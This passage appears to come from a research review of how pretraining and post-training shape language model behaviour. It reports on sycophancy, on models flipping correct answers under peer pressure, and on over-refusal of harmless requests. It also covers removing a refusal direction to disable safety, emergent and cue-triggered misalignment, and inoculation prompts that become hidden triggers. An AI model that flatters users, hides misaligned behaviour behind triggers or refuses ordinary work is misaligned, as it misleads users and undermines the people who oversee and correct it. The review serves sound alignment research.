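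*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) cites a formal proof by Shapira and colleagues that RLHF amplifies a sycophantic tendency already present in the base model. So it matters how sycophantic base models are before RLHF.

### Conflicting results from early base models

Sharma and colleagues tested only assistants. Perez and colleagues had earlier included models without RLHF, and the large ones already strongly favored the user's view. This is odd, because it isn't obvious why a base model would predict that a character called "Assistant" agrees with people.

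*openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a different result for OpenAI's models on the same kind of question. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the user's view made no difference. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were sycophantic. A reader wondered whether the wording at the end of the prompt mattered. When it was changed to "I believe the best answer is (", the base models' rates changed little, to 56.7% and 52.6%.

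Anthropic's models with no RLHF may not have been plain base models. The company had a method of fine-tuning a model to behave as if its prompt began with fourteen conversations featuring a polite and helpful assistant, and may have used it before RLHF. If so, both results would suggest that this form of sycophancy requires some post-training, though not necessarily RLHF.

### Agreeing with users who are right

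The regression by Sharma and colleagues has a weakness of its own. It counts agreement with the user in general, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two. A language model graded how agreeable each response was on a seven-step scale and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then compared preferred responses with rejected ones in three datasets:

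| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims (points) | Gap on invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, but in Chatbot Arena the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Even a weak preference could matter. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about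 59% of the time in both datasets, and in the calculation above, 56% could already have a large effect.

Two other cases show more directly that the training signal can increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a language model as judge, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the value had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. However, they had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

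The other case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 after users complained about its flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other reward signals that limited sycophancy. If OpenAI's explanation is right, human feedback made a finished assistant more sycophantic.

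### Three models agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying pressure from other models. They took 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy, chose one wrong answer for each, and had three language models write short arguments for it. The model under test saw the question, the arguments and a statement that all three models agreed. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which let a base model answer by completing the sentence.

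They applied three kinds of pressure to both base and instruct models. The first was a user message quoting arguments from three named models, and the second presented the same arguments without names. In the third, the arguments appeared in the assistant's earlier turns, as if the model under test had written them.

A model can abandon a correct answer only if it had one, so Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability above 80% without pressure. To compare a base model with its instruct version, they used the questions on which both met this threshold. This is sensible, but it leaves out many questions that were hard for the base models. The Llama base model met the threshold on 203 of the 400 questions and the Mistral base model on 189.

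On these shared questions, the base model gave way at least as often as the instruct model in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the most striking case, Qwen 2.5 7B with the arguments in the assistant's turns, the rate fell from 92.0% in the base model to 37.9% in the instruct model. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the vulnerability comes from pretraining and that post-training partly repairs it.

They also report rates for each model on the questions that it passed itself (base first, then instruct):

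| Model | Named models | Unnamed sources | Assistant's own turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% / 75.8% | 90.6% / 81.0% | 100.0% / 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2% / 87.2% | 73.5% / 56.8% | 96.3% / 100.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% / 15.2% | 50.0% / 24.6% | 56.9% / 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8% / 8.3% | 7.6% / 10.7% | 92.1% / 43.2% |

The base model gave way at least as often as the instruct model in ten of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions are in Mistral, one with named models and the other with the assistant's turns. With named models, Mistral's instruct model gave way 29 points more often than its base model in the table. Some of the other ten results are very close. For example, the ten include a tie with named models, where both versions of Qwen gave way on 4.8% of the shared questions.

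In the table, the base models gave way more often by an average of about 9 points, but this difference comes entirely from four cells, the three for Gemma and the last one for Qwen. In the other eight cells, the instruct models gave way slightly more often on average. So the study is good evidence that models can have this weakness without post-training, but weaker evidence that post-training generally reduces it.

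### What the rates measure

The Gemma results depend on an unusual measure. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the rate as the share of correct answers that flip, but they calculate it from the residual stream at layer 25. They first find the average state for each answer, A to D, in runs without pressure. They then count a model as giving way if its state under pressure is closer to the average for the chosen wrong answer than to that for the correct one.

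This comparison has only two outcomes, so a model whose state had merely become scrambled would score about 50%. When Kumarappan and Mujoo applied the measure at the wrong position in the prompt, all 16 conditions scored between 43% and 49%, and they rightly dismissed the result as an artefact. The Gemma base model's scores of 50% to 57% under all three kinds of pressure look uncomfortably similar. Counting the answer letters it actually gave would settle whether its state had merely become scrambled.

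It is also unclear what the base models saw in place of chat roles. Kumarappan and Mujoo write that they put every prompt through the model's official chat template, but a base model may never have learned what the template's markers mean. Qwen's base model gave way on 5% of questions when a user quoted three models and on 92% when the same arguments appeared in the assistant's turns. It may have learned the markers from instruction data during pretraining. It could also have been continuing a pattern, since a speaker who has answered A three times in a transcript will probably answer A again.

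The internal evidence is similarly limited, because Kumarappan and Mujoo intervened only on instruct models. When they copied the Llama instruct model's residual stream from a run without pressure into a run with it, at layer 18 or later, they restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer, so the corruption had happened by that layer. They repeated this in Mistral's instruct model. For the Llama base model, they report only that the wrong answer overtook the correct one at about the same depth, in layers 17 to 18, compared with layer 17 in the instruct model. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the two versions share a mechanism.

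### Pleasing a user and trusting the text

Giving way to three models differs from flattering a user, because the agreement of three sources is some evidence about a history question. A model that takes it into account isn't necessarily at fault. By the definition of a vulnerability used so far, the clearest failures occur when the arguments are worthless. When Kumarappan and Mujoo asked for deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments, the Llama instruct model gave way on 30% of questions if a user quoted the arguments and on 93% if they appeared in its own turns.

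Much of the effect doesn't seem to depend on a social relationship. The Llama instruct model gave way on 64% of questions when it was told only "The correct answer is X", with no arguments and no mention of other models. It gave way on only 44% when a user aggressively insisted on the wrong answer and claimed to have no patience for mistakes. When one of the three quoted models dissented and argued for the correct answer, the rate of giving way fell from 76% to 5%.

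A base model usually predicts text well by following such statements, because text that states an answer and then begins "The correct answer is (" nearly always repeats that answer. The base model may therefore give way because it is continuing the document, whereas the instruct model may do so because it treats the speaker as reliable or aims to satisfy them.

Models also respond differently to pressure from a user than to pressure from peers. Gemma's instruct model gave way to the insistent user on 51% of its questions but to the three named models on only 15%, while Llama's gave way to the user on 44% and to the named models on 76%. Kumarappan and Mujoo report no figures for a base model under pressure from a single user, so their study doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues' claim about users, although its subtitle, "Why Alignment Alone Won't Fix Multi-Agent Sycophancy", also calls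 giving way to peers "sycophancy".

### Training a model on its own answers

Even if base models have little tendency to please users, post-training can create one with very little data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20 examples in which a user works out a greatest common divisor correctly and the assistant confirms it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, in 78% of cases on average. So although raters have been found to reward agreement mostly when users are right, a model can still learn from such agreement to always agree, especially if, as in this experiment, the training examples never include a user who is wrong.

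Africa and Mani wanted to know what happens to such faults under consistency training, a family of methods that make a model agree with itself. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule picks one, and the model trains on it. They gave models one of four faults on purpose and then applied seven of these methods. The table gives the share of all runs, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in which the fault became less frequent, and the average change in Llama 3.1 8B under five of the methods:

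| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Change in the base model (points) | Change in the instruct model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 25% | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −0.3 | +1.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent behavior. Sycophantic answers follow a standard pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking takes a different form in each task, so requiring consistency strengthens sycophancy and disrupts reward hacking.

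The choice among several answers also seems to contribute. Let s be an answer's score and η(s) the probability that an answer with that score is faulty. If the method picks the best-scoring answer Y* out of k, then

$$P(Y^*\text{ is faulty})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(s_1,\dots,s_k))\big]$$

If higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, choosing the best one increases the fault. Raters who like agreement could also increase sycophancy this way. In most of their experiments, Africa and Mani found that η was nearly flat, so selection can't explain most of the changes. Sycophancy may be an exception. It didn't increase on average when models trained on a single answer without selection (−0.7 points), but it increased in 18 of 20 runs when an independent reward model chose the answer. The average increase in those runs was only 1.5 points.

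Africa and Mani call RLHF strongly protective against sycophancy, based on the contrast between 19.8 and −0.2 points. This is surprising because RLHF is usually blamed for sycophancy, and their experiment doesn't really support the claim. They had already made both models sycophantic by fine-tuning, so they measured how sycophancy responded to more training, not how it arose. The instruct model may also have had less room to get worse. They don't give the two models' starting rates separately, but the average across all models was 78%, and if the instruct model started close to 100%, it couldn't have risen by 20 points. They also didn't test the stages between the two models, so any protection could come from SFT rather than RLHF.

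Earlier work found that the two methods for training models to ignore biasing cues make ordinary assistants less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the models' starting points. The ordinary assistants mostly gave honest answers when the prompt contained no cue, so training reinforced honesty, while the models in their study had already learned to flatter.

### Human errors in base models

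People also tend to go along with a majority, and base models learn from text that people wrote. Giving way to peers could therefore be one of many human habits that a model acquires in pretraining. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants. For each response y that a participant gave after the transcript x, they computed

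$$-\log P(y\mid x)$$

which is lower when the model predicts the person better.

The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Its average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models and 0.14 over models trained to reason. These gaps are small but seem to be growing. Among Qwen instruct models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

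Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models pick the most common human response less often than base models do. Overconfidence alone wouldn't cause this, because it would lower the probability a model gives to varied human responses without changing which response it picks. The gap between base and post-trained models persisted when the prompt format changed, and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the heuristics and biases in human reasoning and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would fit Qwen's greater resistance to its own supposed earlier answers after post-training, but they don't report separate results for conformity.

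Research on cognitive biases is mixed. Binz and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases faded in newer models with more post-training. Itzhak and colleagues first found that cognitive biases were stronger in tuned models than in base models. In 2025 they swapped tuning data between models to trace where such biases come from. This can separate the effects of pretraining and tuning data, which are confounded when a released base model is compared with its tuned version. If a bias follows the tuning data into a different base model, it comes from that data, whereas if it stays with the base model regardless of the tuning data, it comes from pretraining. The same experiment would be worth doing for sycophancy.

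Post-training doesn't necessarily make models less human-like either; the direction of the change depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from part of the collection, predicted people better than it did before fine-tuning, even on tasks it hadn't trained on (by 0.28 standard deviations).

### Two kinds of agreement

The tendency to repeat an answer asserted in the prompt seems to come from pretraining. Several base models show it, and learning to predict text would be enough to produce it. Post-training greatly reduced this tendency in Qwen when the answer seemed to be the model's own, but hardly changed it in Llama.

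Deference to a user's opinions looks more like a product of post-training. OpenAI's early base models showed little of it, but some of their tuned successors did defer, and the GPT-4o update suggests that a badly balanced reward can increase it. But the evidence from base models is old and comes from two-option questions. RLHF also isn't necessarily the cause, since the 20 examples that taught models to confirm wrong sums were ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

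Kumarappan and Mujoo have most of what they need to distinguish deference from copying. In the Llama instruct model, the rate of giving way rose by about 16 points with each step from an uncertain-sounding user to an authoritative one. If the base model's rate rose just as steeply on the same prompts, sensitivity to the speaker would also come from pretraining. If the base model repeated the wrong answer equally often however confident the user sounded, it would only be copying, and post-training would have added the deference.

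## Refusal and harmful personas

Developers intentionally train models to refuse harmful requests, whereas they don't intend to make them defer to users. Refusal is therefore a good case for studying what safety training does inside a model. The training might add a new mechanism or redirect one that the base model already had. It might also leave in place harmful behaviour that the usual tests don't cover.

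### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 instruct models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and token position they tried, they subtracted a model's mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones. They kept the resulting direction that had the most control over refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The models also depended on this single direction to refuse harmful requests, which makes refusal fragile, because someone who can alter a model's internals can disable it.

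Arditi and colleagues tested whether safety training creates the refusal direction by extracting it from four instruct models and looking for it in their base versions. The base models' residual streams aligned with it much more closely after harmful instructions than after harmless ones, just as in the instruct models. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training uses it for refusal.

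This shows that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, which isn't surprising since they were trained on a great deal of text about crime. Arditi and colleagues didn't steer the base models, so their result doesn't show whether the direction affected refusal before post-training.

### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues write that they do not. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave 100 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, to the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 (built on the same base model) and to Meta's instruct version. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The base model refused 21% of the prompts, the SFT model 99% and the instruct model 98%. All three refused at most 1% of harmless prompts.

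Du and colleagues then extracted a refusal direction from each model and tested it in the same model or a later one. They suppressed the direction on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones:

| Direction from | Tested in | Refusals of harmful prompts when suppressed | Refusals of harmless prompts when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| Base | SFT | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
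| Base | Instruct | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Instruct | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, so the base model's direction has little effect on post-trained models. By contrast, a direction that separates true from false statements worked about equally well whichever of the three models it came from.

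The conclusion fits the instruct model but not the SFT model. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher share than in the base model itself. Suppressing that direction made no difference, so the SFT model can apparently use it to refuse but doesn't need it. Even suppressing the SFT model's own direction left 79% of refusals in place. Refusal may therefore depend on a single direction only after some kinds of post-training, though the SFT result comes from one checkpoint and a different developer trained the instruct model.

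Du and colleagues also report that the base model's refusal direction has a very low cosine with the instruct model's. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. Let d be the difference between the base model's average states on harmful and harmless prompts, and let r be the instruct model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues found, in effect, that d · r is positive. The cosine can still be small if most of d lies in other directions. For example, if d has length 10 and extends only one unit along r, the cosine is 0.1, but the base model's states on harmful prompts are still further along r on average. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token position for each model, so they may have compared directions from different depths.

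The refusal direction from an instruct model also works in the base model, according to a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues that Du and colleagues cite. If so, the base model can already turn this direction into a refusal, and post-training mainly has to make harmful requests activate the direction strongly enough. The base model could have learned this from examples of people declining requests or from chatbot transcripts in its training text. If it learned from the transcripts, its refusals would be a by-product of other models' safety training.

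Developers can also teach safe behaviour during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. On a test of harmful completions, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions with the reflections. This kind of training also has side effects. SafeLM, a different model in the study, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

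Not every instruct model refuses harmful requests. In tests for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. An instruct model may therefore have had a lot of safety training or very little, and its developer may not have published the details.

### Old features with new uses

A single direction is a crude summary of what a model represents. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a finer tool, the sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each residual-stream vector x as a sum of a few of them:

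$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a feature and zᵢ is its strength. In this study the dictionaries had 65,536 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once. Because so few are active, many features have a recognisable meaning, such as Python code.

Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the instruct versions, where they still worked well. The share of variance the dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed from base to instruct.

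On roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, the two models' internal states differed considerably on the same text. The dictionary still described the instruct model's states on these tokens fairly well, but mostly with different features from those active in the base model. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones.

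They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each version of the model, they listed the 64 features that harmful instructions activated most strongly compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to match the instruct model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tried out both combinations in the instruct model:

| | Features active in the instruct model | Features active in the base model |
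|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests when suppressed | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests when added | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, all responses to the harmful requests were safe. The base model's dictionary therefore contained the features that control refusal, but harmful requests activated other features more in the base model. Intervening on the features gives better evidence than a similarity between directions, because it shows that they affect the instruct model's behaviour.

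Post-training may still have added something new. A dictionary trained on the base model can only describe the instruct model in terms of the base model's features. The combination of those features has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it covers about 26% of that direction's squared length (0.51²). The rest could consist of other base-model features or of something that post-training created. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which a dictionary trained on both models at once found features specific to the instruct model, including some for apologies.

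The prompt format also differs between the two models. The instruct model's state was read at the last chat marker, but the base model's was read at a line break after the plain instruction. Some of the difference between the two lists may come from those tokens rather than from training. Running the instruct model on the plain instructions would show how much.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also found that features can change while the overall activations look almost the same. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. At layer 22 of 26, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their descriptions in terms of features had a similarity of only 0.71. He calls his starting model the base model, but it was already an instruct model, so the experiment shows the effect of extra safety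 training.

A cosine of 0.98 is also less impressive than it sounds. Suppose every state in a model shares a large component, and two states are

$$(10,\,1,\,0)\quad\text{and}\quad(10,\,0,\,1)$$

Their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, though the parts that distinguish them have nothing in common. Gemma 3 1B seems to be an extreme case, since Jeong found that even unrelated sentences look almost identical in its base version. If the instruct version is similar, 0.98 could be a substantial change. The change isn't specific to safety. Training on mathematics also lowered the cosine between features to 0.71, and training on logical inference lowered it to 0.56.

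### Narrow training and broad harm

If safety training mostly redirects existing features, further training might redirect them again. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned instruct models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Examples in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) include praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice.

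Misalignment from training on insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough; it also mattered that the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code also made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B less aligned.

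Research on emergent misalignment often uses "base model" to mean the model before the harmful fine-tuning, even if that model is already instruction-tuned. "Starting model" is clearer.

### Malicious characters and helpful assistants

One explanation is that a base model learns to write as many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, and that harmful fine-tuning brings one of them out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2025 with a dictionary of about two million features trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They used it to compare instruct models before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several of the features whose activation increased most were related to malicious personas. Steering towards these features made the original model misbehave, and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

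In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature whose activation fell most responds to explanatory text for consumers when the input is a web page. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's message, and it is the most active feature in the dictionary at that point. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherent answers also stayed below 1%.

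Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when OpenAI weakened them in the original model. Weakening the explanatory feature mostly made answers whimsical and abstract. OpenAI therefore describes the malicious features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

The dictionary comes from the base model, so post-training probably didn't have to create the assistant's manner from scratch. It could activate an existing feature for consumer advice at the start of every reply. But OpenAI steered only post-trained models, so the experiments don't show that this feature protected the base model from anything.

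"Protection" may also be too strong a word, because pushing a model towards the style of a consumer guide would make villainous answers rarer even if the feature had nothing to do with values. The ten features that best restored good behaviour include one for grief-filled notices and one for quotations in official announcements. These have little to do with being an assistant, but a villain would be out of place in both kinds of writing.

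Other research also suggests that harmful fine-tuning leaves earlier structure intact. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues took directions for personality traits from an instruct model and applied them to harmful fine-tuned versions of it. Amplifying directions that separate good from bad social behaviour reduced misalignment to below 3%, while removing them raised it above 40%. One direction that acted as a guardrail is labelled "evil". A model may need such a direction to recognise what it should avoid, or the label may be a poor description.

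Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found less evidence that a persona already existed in the starting model. He fine-tuned four small instruct models on insecure code and counted how many of 115 non-coding questions they answered with stray code. Subtracting the activation direction of the change from the fine-tuned models reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Adding it to the starting models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and had no effect in the other three. Syed interprets the direction as a shift made by fine-tuning rather than a general concept the model already had.

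However, stray code is a weak measure of misalignment. A model that answers an ordinary question with a Python function may have learned to write in that format rather than to pursue a harmful aim. The control result is also suspicious. Syed reports that fine-tuning on secure code had an effect size of exactly 0.0 on the activations, but any training on thousands of examples should change them a little. The control's LoRA adapter may not have been active.

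### Predicting where the harm spreads

If harmful fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil persona, one might expect it to misbehave everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it misbehaves mostly on prompts that the starting model represents as similar to the harmful training data. They measured the distance of a prompt p as

$$D(p)=1-\cos\big(h(p),\mu_{\mathrm{train}}\big)$$

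where h(p) is the starting model's internal state for the prompt and μ_train its average state over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A judge model scored the answers to 822 new prompts for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

After harmful training, models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73. For the same models before harmful training, it averaged only −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

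These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance would predict a single answer less well. Li and colleagues also report results from the best layer for each model, though the relationship held in many layers.

Li and colleagues found that training examples written as code produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. There was also no single direction for misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

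Li and colleagues argue that these results refute the persona explanation. As a comparison, they told starting models in the system message to be evil. The average correlation between distance and evil was then only −0.08, against −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the average of −0.08 conceals large differences:

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | With an evil system prompt |
|---|---|---|
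| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

In Olmo, the explicit evil persona followed distance from the training data as closely as the fine-tuned model did. The two explanations are compatible in any case, because fine-tuning could bring out a malicious persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, and distance would then predict where it appears.

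The distances show that the way a model organises prompts before harmful training affects where the harm spreads. They don't show whether this organisation comes from pretraining or post-training, because the starting models were all instruct models. Computing the same distances in the base versions would be a simple test. If the base-model distances predicted the harm just as well, pretraining would be enough to explain its spread.

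### Does safety training make a model easier to corrupt?

Studies that start only from instruct models can't show whether earlier alignment training makes emergent misalignment stronger or weaker. Africa and Mani induced it in both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so a base model can apparently acquire it. But they don't report how strong it was in each version.

Either result is plausible. OpenAI's experiments suggest that post-training strengthens features that keep a model in the role of a helpful assistant. A base model has less of this protection, so a few thousand bad examples might change it more. But an instruct model has learned to answer almost everything as one persona, so bad examples that corrupt the persona could affect every conversation. A base model might instead learn the same examples as one more kind of document and behave normally elsewhere.

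To measure the difference, one would fine-tune both versions on insecure code and on secure code, and give them all the same questions in a form that a base model can complete. If M is the share of misaligned answers, the effect of earlier post-training is

$$\big(M^{\mathrm{instruct}}_{\mathrm{insecure}}-M^{\mathrm{instruct}}_{\mathrm{secure}}\big)-\big(M^{\mathrm{base}}_{\mathrm{insecure}}-M^{\mathrm{base}}_{\mathrm{secure}}\big)$$

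The secure-code models are essential controls because a base model continues all sorts of text, so some of its answers will look misaligned even without harmful training. A positive result would mean that post-training had made the model more vulnerable.

### Safe on the test, harmful in context

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on such examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that with either method, the harmful behaviour can persist in particular contexts, which they call conditional misalignment.

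In one of their datasets, recipes with fish included something poisonous and the rest were harmless. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and did as well as before on the TruthfulQA benchmark. But it gave some misaligned answers when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three such questions.

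The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models on eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work. They asked each question 100 times, with and without a system message that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table also includes models trained on insecure code first and on helpful conversations afterwards, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class:

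| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
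| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the last row, the cue was a note that the answer was for teaching materials. GPT-4o barely reacted to that cue (0.3%).

This fits the definition of a hidden channel used so far, because the format of an answer shouldn't affect whether it is harmful, and someone reading a request for a Python string wouldn't expect it to. It could also matter in practice. If 10% of conversations with the first model in the table contained the coding cue, the model would give misaligned answers in over 2% of all its conversations, even though it gave almost none on the standard test.

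The remedies didn't cause the misaligned answers to questions that resemble coding tasks, though. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code already gave misaligned answers to 65% of these questions and 20% of ordinary ones. Adding helpful conversations to the training data almost eliminated the misaligned answers to ordinary questions but left many of those to coding-like questions. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in specific contexts, and that the remedies mainly undo the general change.

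Training on good behaviour afterwards also seems to leave much less misalignment than mixing good and bad examples, at least in this experiment. After GPT-4o was trained on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers to the cued questions were misaligned, or about three in 800, and most of these were on two of the eight questions. This misalignment rate is still about ten times the rate without the cue.

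### When the remedy becomes the trigger

Inoculation prompting is a third remedy. The developer gives the harmful training examples a system message that explains or permits the behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The developer leaves the message out at test time.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system message that described the assistant as malicious. The resulting models behaved well without a system message. Some innocent system messages, such as one telling the model to be a truth-seeking AI, brought the misalignment back, at rates of up to 31% depending on the message. The same messages had no such effect on GPT-4.1 before this training or on models trained on secure code.

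In a more extreme experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format whose answers matched facts about Hitler. Without inoculation, models given that format said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten more models with a system message about adopting an unexpected character in roleplay. One still often called itself Hitler without the message, and they left that model out of later tests. The other nine almost never did so without the message but nearly always did with it. Messages that shared only a few words with the original could also bring out the Hitler persona, and so could one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

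Here inoculation did create a new trigger, since models trained without it showed no consistent response to these messages. The near-100% rate is only for naming Hitler. The share of misaligned answers was 11% without inoculation, and after inoculation it was 6% without the message and 13% with it. A second inoculation message worked much better, since only very similar messages brought back the Hitler persona. The danger therefore depends heavily on the wording, and Dubiński and colleagues rightly describe these two cases as illustrations rather than a general pattern.

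Making the training more like reinforcement learning reduced the problem. In another experiment, the models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a message that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the same message, compared with 11.6% when it learned from its own. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek, including the reasoning behind the wrong answers helped even more, reducing the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

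### How much of this applies to RLHF

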